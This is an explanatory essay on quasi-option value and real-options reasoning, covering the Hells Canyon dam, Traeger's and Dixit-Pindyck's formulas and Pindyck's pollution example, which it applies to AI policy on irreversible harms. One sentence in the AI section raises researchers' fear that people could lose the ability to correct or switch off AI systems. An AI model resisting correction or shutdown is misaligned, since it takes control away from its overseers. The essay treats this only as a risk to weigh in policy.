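# Quasi-option value and acting early to keep AI harms reversible

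## The problem of deciding before the evidence is in

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the extra value of putting off an irreversible step when better information may arrive before the choice has to be final. An irreversible step is one that nobody can undo, or that would cost too much to undo. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher coined the term in 1974, and Claude Henry published much the same idea that year. They were thinking about dams and wilderness, but economists have since applied the idea to mining, climate policy and genetically modified crops. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because some harms from AI could become permanent before anyone has clear evidence of them.

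### The dam in Hells Canyon

The idea grew partly out of a plan to dam the Snake River, according to Costello and Kolstad's *Mining and Quasi-Option Value* (2015). The river runs between Idaho and Oregon through Hells Canyon, a gorge that is exceptionally good for generating electricity because it is narrow and steep-walled and the flow is heavy. Banzhaf's *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (2016) recounts that the utility Idaho Power had already won the right to build three dams there when a consortium of four other utilities proposed another one downstream in 1957. A public power agency and the federal Department of the Interior brought rival plans, and for a decade the argument was over who should build.

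In 1967 the US Supreme Court sent the case back to the Federal Power Commission, the licensing agency, and ordered it to consider whether anyone should build at all. The majority also complained that the record contained little on whether delaying construction might serve the public better than starting at once. When the commission took up the case again, it heard from John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, whose team included Fisher.

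The standard tool for such a case is net present value (NPV): a project's expected benefits minus its expected costs, with later amounts discounted to today. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so an even chance of $100 or nothing counts as $50. Discounting allows for the fact that a dollar in hand can earn a return, which makes a dollar due later worth less. If b and c are the benefits and costs in year t, and i is the yearly discount rate, then

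NPV = Σ (bₜ − cₜ) / (1 + i)ᵗ

where the sum runs over all the years of the project. At 9 percent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $42 now. The usual rule is to go ahead when NPV is positive and, if two projects exclude each other, to take the one with the higher figure.

The usual comparison of benefits and losses favored the dam. Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, estimated the dam's benefit, spread evenly over the years, at $2.9 million a year. They valued the boating, fishing and hunting it would destroy or spoil at $895,000 a year by 1976, less than a third as much.

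They then made a correction unrelated to learning. Other power plants were getting cheaper, which would reduce the dam's advantage, while the canyon, which nobody can reproduce, would gain value as incomes and population grew. With those trends included and a 9 percent discount rate, the dam's present value was $13.8 million. Each dollar of first-year benefit from the untouched canyon had a present value of about $172, because the benefit would grow. The canyon therefore needed to yield only about $80,000 in its first year to match the dam, and its estimated benefit was more than ten times that. Krutilla and Cicchetti stopped there, noting that the value of keeping an option open might decide other cases but was not needed to decide this one, even though Hells Canyon had prompted the theory. Nobody built the dam, and the U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 94-199* (1975), made the Snake a protected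 wild river from the existing Hells Canyon Dam down to Pittsburgh Landing.

### What a now-or-never comparison leaves out

The method still seemed flawed. As Costello and Kolstad describe it, the conventional analysis could allow for uncertainty, but the fact that a wild river would be lost for centuries did not affect the result. Once an analyst replaces the valley's unknown future value with its average, the formula gives the same result whether or not anyone could later remove the dam.

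According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on environmental cost-benefit analysis, most cost-benefit studies compare the expected value of developing a site with the expected value of preserving it for good. This leaves out the option of preserving it for now and deciding later. Only the decision to build is irreversible, since a site left alone can still be developed next year.

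Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, draws this as a decision tree with two periods. Building the dam in the first period settles the outcome for both. If the decision-maker preserves the valley in the first period, she chooses again in the second, after learning whether the valley's value is high or low. If it is high she keeps the valley, and if it is low she builds. A now-or-never comparison undervalues preservation because it includes the second-period loss from keeping a valley that turns out to be worth less than the dam, which she would avoid by building.

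An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, in present values, the dam yields 10 in the first period and 50 in the second, and that a preserved valley will turn out in the second period to be worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds. Building now gives 60 and preserving for good gives 50 on average, so the dam has the higher expected NPV. But waiting gives up only the first 10. In the second period the decision-maker keeps the valley if it proves to be worth 100, and otherwise builds and collects 50. This averages 75, so waiting is better than both building now and preserving for good.

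The result depends on the odds. If the valley has only one chance in ten of being valuable, waiting averages 55 and she should build at once. Costello and Kolstad make the general point that uncertainty and irreversibility can nudge a decision towards keeping an option, but by no means imply that one should always keep it. (The formula for quasi-option value isolates the part of the gain that comes from the new information.)

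The argument requires three conditions: uncertainty about benefits or costs, irreversibility, and a chance to learn before a later decision. If the decision-maker already knew the valley's value, she would have no reason to wait. If she could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, she could build today and change her mind after learning more. Mäler observes that the prospect of better information would then have no bearing on the first decision. And if she were never going to learn more, she would face the same odds after waiting a year and would have lost that year's electricity.

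In this theory, deep uncertainty is a reason to wait only if waiting can reduce it. Otherwise, the OECD chapter states, delay gains nothing. The information must also be capable of changing the decision. If the decision-maker would build whatever a survey of the valley found, the survey gives her no reason to wait. According to Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the freedom to postpone is valuable only because she will learn something, and what she learns is valuable only because she can still act on it.

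### Where the idea came from, and the older "option value"

Krutilla made part of the argument in his 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered". According to Banzhaf, he pointed out that a decision to preserve leaves development open, while a decision to develop rules out preservation. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti then modelled how much of a natural area to develop over time when development is irreversible, in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972). If development were reversible, a planner could build when demand for development was high and restore the land when demand fell. Since she cannot restore it, she should build less when demand peaks.

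Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, added uncertainty, and with it the possibility of learning. They found that in certain important cases, uncertainty about environmental costs lowers the net benefit of an activity, and efficient policy will then generally involve "some restriction" of it. Henry published two papers on the subject in the same year. One gave economists the phrase "irreversibility effect", and the other, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), used "option value" for what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

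Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" because "option value" already had another meaning. Burton Weisbrod had written in 1964 about people who might someday want to visit a park, and other economists had turned his point into a definition. For someone who might visit Yellowstone, this older option value is the most she would pay today, before knowing whether she will go, to keep the park available to her, minus the average of what the park would be worth to her over all her possible futures.

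That gap comes from risk aversion, the preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average payoff. It resembles the extra amount people pay for insurance above what they can expect to get back. It can exist even if nobody learns anything before a later decision. Mäler shows that it can be positive or negative, depending partly on how the park's value to the visitor changes with her income, so it does not always favour the park. Quasi-option value, by contrast, arises only when there is a later decision and news can arrive before it. It does not require risk aversion, and the dam example above used only averages. In Fisher's model it also cannot be negative, since someone who is free to ignore news is no worse off for receiving it.

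### Degrees of irreversibility

The two-period example treats building as completely irreversible. Most real steps can be undone to some degree, depending on how much that would cost and how long it would take. The OECD chapter gives the example of a primary forest that farmers have cleared. A secondary forest may grow back and look much the same, but its ecology will be different.

*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes a lake where nutrients from sewage have fed the growth of algae. Stopping the sewage does not simply reverse the process, because the algae have absorbed the nutrients and recycle them as they die and sink. Trout may need many years to return, or may never return if another fish has taken their place. Fisher and Hanemann treat irreversible damage as the extreme case of slow recovery, in which recovery takes longer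 than any period the decision-maker plans for. The same damage can therefore be temporary to a planner who looks a century ahead and, for practical purposes, permanent to one who looks ten years ahead.

It also matters whether anything else can make up for the loss. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) put the wholesale loss of species among consequences that are both impossible to reverse and difficult to lessen. When a power plant wears out, by contrast, another plant can supply the same electricity.

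Often nobody knows beforehand how reversible a step will be. Mäler also finds that, in this case, the best amount of development is smaller than if the change were known to be reversible, and that it shrinks as the probability of irreversibility rises. This holds even when no further information will arrive, so it is a reason for caution separate from quasi-option value.

The lake also differs from the dam in that the irreversible harm comes from failing to act, which Fisher and Hanemann call a sin of omission rather than commission. Keeping options open may then mean intervening early, by building a treatment plant while the lake can still recover. But if the lake turns out to have been safe, the money spent on the plant cannot be recovered either. The OECD chapter finds the same pattern in climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but risks irreversible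 warming.

### The question for AI

Allowing an AI development may be irreversible. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A hospital or ministry that reorganises its work around AI may, ten years later, employ no one who can do the work without it. Some researchers fear a far worse outcome, in which people can no longer correct or switch off AI systems. Nobody knows how likely the gravest of these harms are, but evidence about them could improve over the next few years. If it would improve in time to change what people do, then all three conditions hold and there is a case for restraint now, even where the expected benefits of going ahead exceed the expected costs.

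Restricting a development may also cause irreversible losses. If a rule delays a medicine that AI would have helped to find, lifting the rule later does not help the patients who died in the meantime. Research teams that break up may not re-form, and firms cannot recover some of what they spend on compliance even if the legislature repeals the rule. A restriction can also interfere with the learning that was supposed to justify it. Surveyors could study Hells Canyon without damming it, but people may learn some facts about an AI system only by building and using it, so a halt would delay that learning along with the risk. The right choice may therefore vary between AI developments, depending on which loss would be harder to repair and whether the useful evidence comes from waiting or from going ahead.

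## How quasi-option value is calculated

In the dam example with even odds, waiting was worth 75 on average and building at once was worth 60. The difference of 15 combines the gain from learning what the valley is worth before committing and the loss of the dam's electricity in the meantime. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the two with a model small enough to work through by hand.

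### The two-period model

The decision-maker first chooses whether to take an irreversible step now, such as flooding a valley, building a factory or publishing an AI model's weights. Traeger writes x₁ = 1 if she takes it and x₁ = 0 if she holds back, and uses x₂ in the same way for the second period. Because the step is irreversible, x₂ must be 1 if x₁ = 1. If she holds back, she can still choose either 0 or 1 later.

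Her payoff is the sum of a first-period part, u₁(x₁), and a second-period part, u₂(x₁, x₂, θ), already discounted to today. Here θ (theta) stands for whatever she does not yet know, such as the value of the valley. In this model, she learns θ between the two periods whether or not she has taken the step. E[ ] means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by probability.

Taking the step now is worth

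V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

News does not affect this figure, since she has nothing left to decide. For the dam it is 10 + 50 = 60.

The value of holding back depends on what she will be able to do later. If she must choose now or never, holding back means giving up the step for good, and it is worth

Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

where n stands for "never". At even odds the valley is worth 50 on average, so Vⁿ(0) = 50.

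Now let her postpone the step, but suppose she will learn nothing before the second period. She might as well settle her plan today, and she picks whichever later choice has the higher average:

Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]}

Keeping the valley and building the dam later both average 50, so permission to postpone adds nothing here and Vᵖ(0) is also 50.

If she can postpone and will also learn θ, she picks the better choice for each value that θ might take:

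Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}]

For the dam this is the average of 100 and 50, or 75.

The formulas for Vᵖ(0) and Vˡ(0) differ only in the order of "max" and "E". If she chooses without news, she gets the higher of the two options' average values. News lets her pick the better option in each case, so her average is at least as high.

### The decision rule

The three quantities that matter for the decision are differences between these values:

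NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0)

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

Net present value (NPV) is the ordinary comparison between taking the step now and never taking it. Simple option value (SOV), Traeger's term, is the gain from being able to take the step later, even if the decision-maker learns nothing new. Quasi-option value (QOV) is the value that learning adds, given that she has postponed the step.

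Adding SOV and QOV to the now-or-never value of holding back gives Vˡ(0), its full value. She should take the step now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides turns this into Traeger's rule: take the step now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

The table applies the rule to the dam for different odds that the valley will prove valuable. The payoffs stay the same.

| Chance that the valley is valuable | NPV | SOV | QOV | QOV + SOV | Better choice |
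| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50 | 40 | 5 | 45 | Build now |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 | Wait |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 | Wait |
| 80% | −20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Wait |

At 30 percent, NPV is twice QOV, yet she should wait, because waiting averages 65 and building now yields 60. Someone who compared NPV with QOV alone would leave out SOV and wrongly build. She can still build the dam in the next period, so, as Traeger points out, the loss from waiting is the cost of delaying the project rather than its NPV.

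That cost is NPV − SOV, so the rule can also be stated more simply as waiting if the news is worth more than the delay costs. In the first three rows the delay costs 10, the value of the first period's electricity. The news is worth more than that at 30 and 50 percent, but only 5 at 10 percent. At 80 percent the cost of delay is negative, so preserving the valley is better than building even if she never learns anything more.

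### Traeger's two examples

Traeger's own examples add discounting. An investment costs 1 and is equally likely to succeed or fail. If the decision-maker does nothing, she gets zero. If she postpones the investment, its cost and benefits arrive one period later, so she multiplies them by a discount factor β, the value today of 1 received next period.

In the version where the investment only breaks even, success brings 2 and failure brings nothing. Investing now is worth −1 + ½ × 2 = 0, so NPV = 0. Investing later without news has an average value of zero too, so SOV = 0. With news, she invests later only if she knows that the investment will succeed. She then gains 1, worth β today, and this happens half the time. Hence

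QOV = β/2

Under the ordinary net present value (NPV) rule, the investor is indifferent between investing and doing nothing. Waiting is better for any discount factor above zero once she counts the value of what she would learn.

Traeger then raises the payoff from success to 4. Investing now is worth −1 + ½ × 4 = 1. If she postpones without news, she expects the same gain of 1 a period late, so SOV = β. With news she invests only in the good case, where she gains 3. This is worth ½ × 3β = 1.5β on average, and the learning therefore adds 1.5β − β, so QOV is again β/2. She should wait only if

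β + β/2 > 1

which means β must exceed 2/3. With β = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35 and investing now is worth 1. With β = 0.6, waiting is worth only 0.9, and she should invest at once although she would learn just as much by waiting.

The discount factor depends on how long the news takes to arrive. At the 9 percent annual rate that Krutilla and Cicchetti used for Hells Canyon, it falls to 2/3 after about 4.7 years. An investor using that rate should therefore wait if the answer will come in three years and go ahead if it will take five.

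### What the figure measures

QOV is β/2 in both examples, even though success is worth twice as much in one, because QOV depends on the mistakes that news would prevent, and the amount at stake in those mistakes is the same. In the more profitable example, an investor without news would plan to invest later, and half the time she would lose 1. In the break-even example, she could do no better without news than plan never to invest, and half the time she would miss a gain of 1.

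The same calculation works for the dam. If there is a 30 percent chance that the valley is valuable, her best plan without news is to build in the second period. That plan would be wrong 30 percent of the time, and she would then lose 50, the difference between a valley worth 100 and a dam worth 50. So QOV is 0.3 × 50 = 15. At 80 percent, she would plan to keep the valley, which would be wrong 20 percent of the time, so QOV is 0.2 × 50 = 10. QOV is highest at 50 percent, where she is least able to tell which plan is right.

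Fisher and Krutilla reach the same quantity by asking how to correct a planner who ignores the prospect of learning. She compares V(1) with Vᵖ(0), which undervalues preservation. The subsidy to preservation that would make her choose correctly equals QOV. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) instead applies the correction as a notional tax on development. In the all-or-nothing case, the tax equals the subsidy.

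Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a partly hypothetical calculation with more realistic magnitudes. Botanists had found a perennial wild relative of corn in the Mexican state of Jalisco, and breeders hoped to use it to develop corn that farmers would not need to replant every year. Fisher and Hanemann asked what it would be worth to preserve such habitat while the research continued. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 percent chance that developing it would bring a benefit, up to $7 billion.

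On average, future development was worth $3.111 billion and future preservation $0.763 billion. A planner who expected no news would therefore develop the land eventually and would only have to decide whether to start now. But QOV was $328 million, so a planner who expected research results should develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. A small chance of a very valuable plant was enough to produce a sizeable QOV, because the research might overturn the plan to develop.

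All these calculations assume that the news reveals the valley's value with certainty, but weaker evidence is worth less. Suppose that the valley has even odds of being valuable and that a survey will identify its value correctly 80 percent of the time. After a favourable survey the valley is worth 80 on average, so she keeps it. After an unfavourable one it is worth 20, so she builds for 50. Waiting is now worth 65, and QOV falls from 25 to 15, which still exceeds the 10 she loses by delaying. The two are equal when the survey is right 70 percent of the time. If it were right only 60 percent of the time, QOV would be 5 and she should build at once.

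### When quasi-option value is zero

If no news will come before the second choice, Vˡ(0) equals Vᵖ(0) and QOV is zero. QOV is also zero if the news could not change her plan, for example if the valley will turn out to be worth either 60 or 100 and a later dam would yield only 50.

Reversibility takes more care. The short formula for QOV compares two ways of holding back, so it remains positive even if she could undo the step for free. It is only a reason to hold back because taking the step would make the news useless. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, set out a longer formula that makes this visible:

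QOV = [Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)] − [Vˡ(1) − Vᵖ(1)]

The first bracket is the value of new information to someone who has not taken the step, and the second is its value to someone who has. If the step is irreversible, the second bracket is zero, which leaves the short formula. If they can undo the step for free, the information is worth the same before and after it, so the brackets cancel.

The same formula covers the cases in between. Suppose the odds are even again, and she could remove the dam and restore the valley at a cost of k. If the valley proved valuable, she would gain 50 by removing the dam, so she would do it whenever k was below 50. For k in that range, learning gives waiting an advantage of k/2. If restoration costs 10, that advantage is 5, less than the 10 she would lose by delaying, so she should build now and remove the dam if the valley proves valuable. If restoration costs more than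 20, she should wait. At 50 or more, restoration is not worth paying for, so the dam is irreversible for her purposes even if engineers know how to remove it.

### Hanemann's bound

QOV is easy to confuse with the value of information, a standard quantity in decision theory. The value of information is the most that a decision-maker who cares only about averages would pay for news before making any choice. It equals the value of her best choice when she will learn, minus the value of her best choice when she will not:

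value of information = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vᵖ(0)}

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that QOV is distinct from the value of information but bounded by it, at least when the choice is all or nothing. Fisher and Hanemann show that this is a lower bound, so QOV is always at least as large as the value of information.

The reason is that QOV is calculated on the assumption that she holds back, and news is most useful to someone who has held back. With an 80 percent chance of a valuable valley, she would hold back whether or not she expected news, so QOV and the value of the news to her are both 10. With a 10 percent chance, she would build now in either case. The news is then worth nothing to her because she would never use it, while QOV is still 5. With a 30 percent chance, she would build if she expected no news and wait if she did. The news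 raises her expected payoff from 60 to 65, a gain of 5, while QOV is 15. In this model, the prospect of news cannot persuade her to build when she would otherwise have waited, because news raises only the value of waiting.

QOV is the value of new information to someone who has already decided to wait, so a positive QOV does not by itself justify waiting. The losses from waiting may still exceed the value of the information.

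### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought real-options theory to a wide audience, start from finance. A call option gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory has a similar right, and uses it up when it builds. Their option value is what the firm gains from being free to choose when to build, compared with having to build now or never. In Traeger's notation,

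DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}

where DPOV stands for Dixit-Pindyck option value. Their best-known example is a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 this year. From next year the price will be either 300 or 100 for good, with even odds, and the discount rate is 10 percent.

If the firm builds now, it earns 200 this year and an average of 200 in every later year. The later earnings have a present value of 2,000, and after the cost of the factory, NPV is 600. If the firm waits a year without learning anything, it expects the same NPV of 600 one year later, which is worth 545 today. If it waits and learns the price, it builds only if the price is 300. It then gains 1,700, which is worth 1,545 today. The chance of this is one half, so waiting is worth 773. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework*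 (2015) compares the two option values for this factory. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 773 − 600 = 173, while QOV is 773 − 545, or about 227 using unrounded figures.

The gap between them is the 55 that the firm would lose by building the same factory a year late. The Dixit-Pindyck value is what remains after the firm has paid for the delay, and QOV is the value of the news before that deduction. Traeger's general formula linking them comes to

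DPOV = max{QOV + SOV, NPV} − max{NPV, 0}

If waiting is best and NPV is positive, the value of the option to wait is QOV + SOV − NPV. If building now is best, the option is worth zero because the firm would not use it. If NPV is negative, a firm with a now-or-never choice would refuse the project anyway, so the formula excludes the avoided loss from the option's value.

Traeger illustrates a negative NPV by lowering the payoff from success in his break-even investment from 2 to 1.5, which makes the NPV −1/4. Waiting for news is then worth (1 + β)/4 more than investing now. Refusing outright would also be worth 1/4 more than investing now, so the Dixit-Pindyck value counts only the remaining β/4. QOV is also β/4.

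Under the decision rule, the decision-maker waits if the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive. If it is zero, the decision-maker applies the usual test and takes the step if its NPV is positive.

### The dispute over whether they are the same

Fisher argued in 1997, in a paper published in a journal in 2000, that QOV and the Dixit-Pindyck value are equivalent. He wanted environmental economists to be able to use results from the much larger literature on investment. He wrote the Dixit-Pindyck value in the notation of the land-development model and subtracted one maximum from the other. The terms for building appeared in both, so he cancelled them, which left QOV.

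Those terms cancel only if holding back is the best choice both with and without news. In the dam example at even odds, a decision-maker who expected no news would build, because building is worth 60 and holding back is worth 50. Being able to wait for news is therefore worth 75 − 60 = 15, while QOV is 75 − 50 = 25.

Mensink and Requate (2003) identified the flaw in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into QOV and a "pure postponement value", the effect of delay when nobody learns anything. In Traeger's terms, the pure postponement value equals SOV − NPV, which is −10 for the dam and −55 for the widget factory. Fisher published a one-page reply in 2005. According to the 2015 finance paper, he conceded there that the Dixit-Pindyck value and QOV are equal only in special cases.

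Aslaksen and Synnestvedt defend part of Fisher's argument. Fisher may have had in mind a planner who would hold back even without news, as is common in disputes about preservation, whereas Mensink and Requate were considering an investor who would otherwise go ahead. For a planner who would hold back anyway, the two values are the same if the baseline for not building now includes the chance to build later. Dixit and Pindyck use never building as the baseline, in which case SOV can make the two values differ.

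Suppose a project would lose 10 if started today but gain 20 if started next year, and the firm would learn nothing in between, so QOV is zero. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 20, because a firm that had to choose now or never would refuse the project and gain nothing. Fisher therefore went too far in holding that the freedom to postpone is valuable only because of what the decision-maker will learn, since it can also be valuable when a project does better if started later.

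The same case answers an objection to Hanemann's bound. *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* concludes that Hanemann was wrong because it treats the value of information as identical to the Dixit-Pindyck value and finds cases where that value exceeds QOV. But the value of information is measured by comparing two people who can both postpone, only one of whom will learn. In this project there is nothing to learn, so the value of information and QOV are both zero, and the bound holds.

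*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014), the published version of Traeger's paper, describes QOV as the value of learning given preservation and the Dixit-Pindyck value as the net value of preservation given learning. But the terms are still used loosely. The OECD chapter cites Traeger for the distinction, then defines QOV as the value of waiting minus the value of developing now or preserving permanently, whichever is higher. When waiting is best, this definition gives the Dixit-Pindyck value, which for the dam is 15, not 25. Anyone comparing published estimates therefore has to check which option's value the analyst subtracted.

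### Which one to use

Traeger thinks the Dixit-Pindyck value is probably more straightforward for deciding whether to wait, because its sign alone settles the question. The finance paper goes further and finds little practical use for QOV. QOV can mislead on its own, and adding SOV to it is just a longer way to reach the same decision as the Dixit-Pindyck value.

QOV also doesn't depend on what the firm could earn right away. If the widget factory's first-year income were 400 instead of 200, with later prices unchanged, building now would be worth 800, more than the 773 from waiting. The firm should then build now, and the Dixit-Pindyck value would fall to zero, but QOV would still be 227. QOV also requires a fixed date for the later decision, while many real choices can be made at any time. The Dixit-Pindyck approach handles such choices more easily.

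These are good reasons not to use QOV alone as a test, but they do not make it redundant, because the Dixit-Pindyck value does not show how much the case for waiting depends on the information expected to arrive. Traeger recommends using QOV together with SOV for this purpose. Fisher and Hanemann suggest finding QOV by asking a decision-maker how much she would pay for information about the future benefits, assuming she has not already given up the option to preserve.

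In the widget example, the firm's choice depends on whether it will learn the price in time. Waiting without that news is worth 545 and building is worth 600, so if the news won't come in time, the firm should build at once. A planner who is 80 percent sure that the valley is valuable should wait with or without the survey. Cancelling the survey would reduce the value of waiting by 10, but waiting would still be worth 20 more than building the dam.

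## Why the same reasoning can favour waiting to intervene

In the dam example, the irreversible step caused the damage, so the value of waiting favoured preserving the valley. But the formulas assign a value to postponing any irreversible step, including a protective one whose cost can't be recovered. If a pollution rule has such a cost, the same calculation can favour letting the pollution continue for a while.

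### How far a project should clear its cost

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) works through this reasoning for firms. It uses the widget factory described earlier with all the figures halved, so the factory costs $800. Next year the price of a widget will either rise or fall by half, and waiting a year is again better than building at once.

The firm should build at once only if the factory costs $642 or less. The finished factory is worth $1,100 on average, so its value has to be about 1.7 times its cost, whereas under the ordinary NPV rule the firm would build at any cost below $1,100. If the factory still costs $800, the firm should build now only if the chance of the higher price is at least 88 percent.

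Most firms can build at any time, and the value of a project keeps moving. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved this version of the problem, opening with a proposed canal that would permanently damage the ecology of Everglades National Park. They assume that the project's value V follows geometric Brownian motion, a random path on which percentage changes in one period do not depend on those in the last. The firm should invest the first time V reaches a threshold V*. If I is the cost of the project and V has no upward or downward trend, then

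V* = I × γ / (γ − 1)

where γ is the number above 1 that solves ½σ²γ(γ − 1) = r. Here r is the discount rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of V's percentage changes over a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, γ is 2, so the project should be worth twice its cost before the firm starts. At 30 percent volatility the multiple is about 2.8. As volatility falls towards zero the multiple falls towards 1, which is the ordinary NPV rule.

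Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, reaches the same rule as the two-period model, which is to wait as long as the news is worth more than what is lost by delaying. A firm whose patent is about to expire, or whose rival is about to enter a market with room for only one producer, loses a lot by waiting and has little time to learn, so the NPV rule is close to correct. Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory predicts. In a panel of US manufacturers, *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* found that greater uncertainty was associated with lower investment.

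### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, treats a government considering a pollution rule much like a firm deciding whether to build a factory. Both face a sunk cost, which for the government is whatever society cannot recover if the rule proves unnecessary. For instance, a utility that has fitted scrubbers to its chimneys has little use for them elsewhere.

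Unlike the firm, the government also has to consider a sunk benefit, which is avoiding irreversible damage that acting later cannot repair. For example, cutting a power station's emissions now avoids adding carbon dioxide that would stay in the atmosphere for centuries. In the AI cases described earlier, compliance spending and delayed medicines are sunk costs of intervention. If a rule stops a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights, the avoided harm is a sunk benefit.

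The sunk cost favours waiting, while the sunk benefit favours acting. Pindyck argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlooks both because it treats the decision as now or never, so it can approve a rule too early or too late. Which error is larger depends on the numbers.

### Pindyck's pollution example

A country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it stays in the environment, and 2 percent of the accumulated stock breaks down annually. A rule ending the emissions for good would cost $2 billion, all of it sunk. The discount rate is 4 percent.

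A ton's yearly damage shrinks by 2 percent a year through decay and by another 4 percent through discounting, so the present value of its total damage is $20/0.06, or about $333. A year's emissions therefore do $100 million of damage, and emissions continuing forever do $100 million/0.04, or $2.5 billion. The rule's NPV is $0.5 billion, so it passes the usual test for adoption.

But in ten years the government will know more. The yearly damage per ton will settle at either $10 or $30, with even odds, so the average is still $20. At $30, ending emissions from then on is worth $3.75 billion, well above the $2 billion cost. At $10, it is worth only $1.25 billion, which is less than the cost. A government that waits will therefore adopt the rule only if the damage turns out to be $30.

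Pindyck weighs the cost of acting now, rather than waiting, against the benefit. A government that waits has an even chance of having to pay the $2 billion ten years later. A dollar due in ten years is worth about 67 cents today, so the expected present value of that payment is $0.670 billion. Acting now costs the full $2 billion, so the opportunity cost of acting now is the difference, $1.330 billion.

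The opportunity benefit is the damage that waiting would allow. Emissions during the first ten years do $0.824 billion of damage on average. If the damage then settles at $10, the government leaves the pollution alone, and the chance of this adds $0.419 billion to the expected damage. The total is $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million even though the rule easily passes the NPV test.

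The decision rule from the two-period model gives the same answer, with the regulation as the irreversible step. Acting now is worth $500 million. Waiting offers an even chance of gaining $1.75 billion in ten years, which is worth $587 million today. QOV is $251 million, because half the time the government learns that the benefit is only $1.25 billion and avoids paying $2 billion for it. Delaying the regulation's average net benefit by ten years costs $165 million. QOV is only slightly larger than the cost of delay, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

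| Yearly decay | Possible damage per ton | Opportunity cost of acting now | Opportunity benefit of acting now | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | $1.330 billion | $0.989 billion | Wait |

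Halving the decay rate makes acting now better than waiting by $162 million. Pindyck attributes this to the greater irreversibility of the damage, but that is only part of the explanation. Pollution that lasts longer also does more total harm, about $400 a ton instead of $333, which doubles the rule's NPV to $1 billion. If the yearly damage figures also fell by a sixth, a ton would do the same total harm as before, and waiting would be better by the same $87 million.

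Pommeret and Prieur (2009) make a related criticism of Pindyck's models in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*. They argue that the irreversibility of the damage makes delay more expensive but generates no option value of its own, because the only option in the models is the option to adopt the rule.

### The good news principle

Widening the range of possible damage to zero or $40 greatly strengthens the case for waiting, even with the slower decay. The average is still $20, so the rule's NPV is unchanged. The government is also as likely as before to want the rule in year ten. But if the pollution proves harmless, a government that waited will have avoided spending $2 billion on a rule that would do no good from year ten onwards.

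Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". He argues that only the low-damage outcome affects the value of waiting, because in the high-damage outcome the government ends up adopting the rule anyway. He took the idea from Bernanke's "bad news principle" for investors, who wait in order to avoid outcomes in which they would regret having invested. A government regrets an expensive pollution rule when the news is good, meaning that the pollution turns out to be mild.

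This result holds only because Pindyck keeps the average fixed. He adds every dollar he takes off the low outcome to the high one, so the same change could equally be described as bad news getting worse. The result therefore doesn't show that policymakers can ignore the worst case.

The result is different if only the bad outcome gets worse. Suppose scientists find that the high figure is $40 instead of $30, while the low figure stays at $10. Much of the pollution from the first ten years will still be in the environment after year ten, and on average it will do more harm. Acting now is then better than waiting by about $65 million. It becomes the better choice once the high figure passes roughly $36.

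Evidence of a possible catastrophe often adds a terrible outcome without making the mild ones milder. In *Global Warming and Extreme Events*, Chen and Funke (2010) included unlikely but extreme events in a real-options model of climate policy, and their results favour pre-emptive action.

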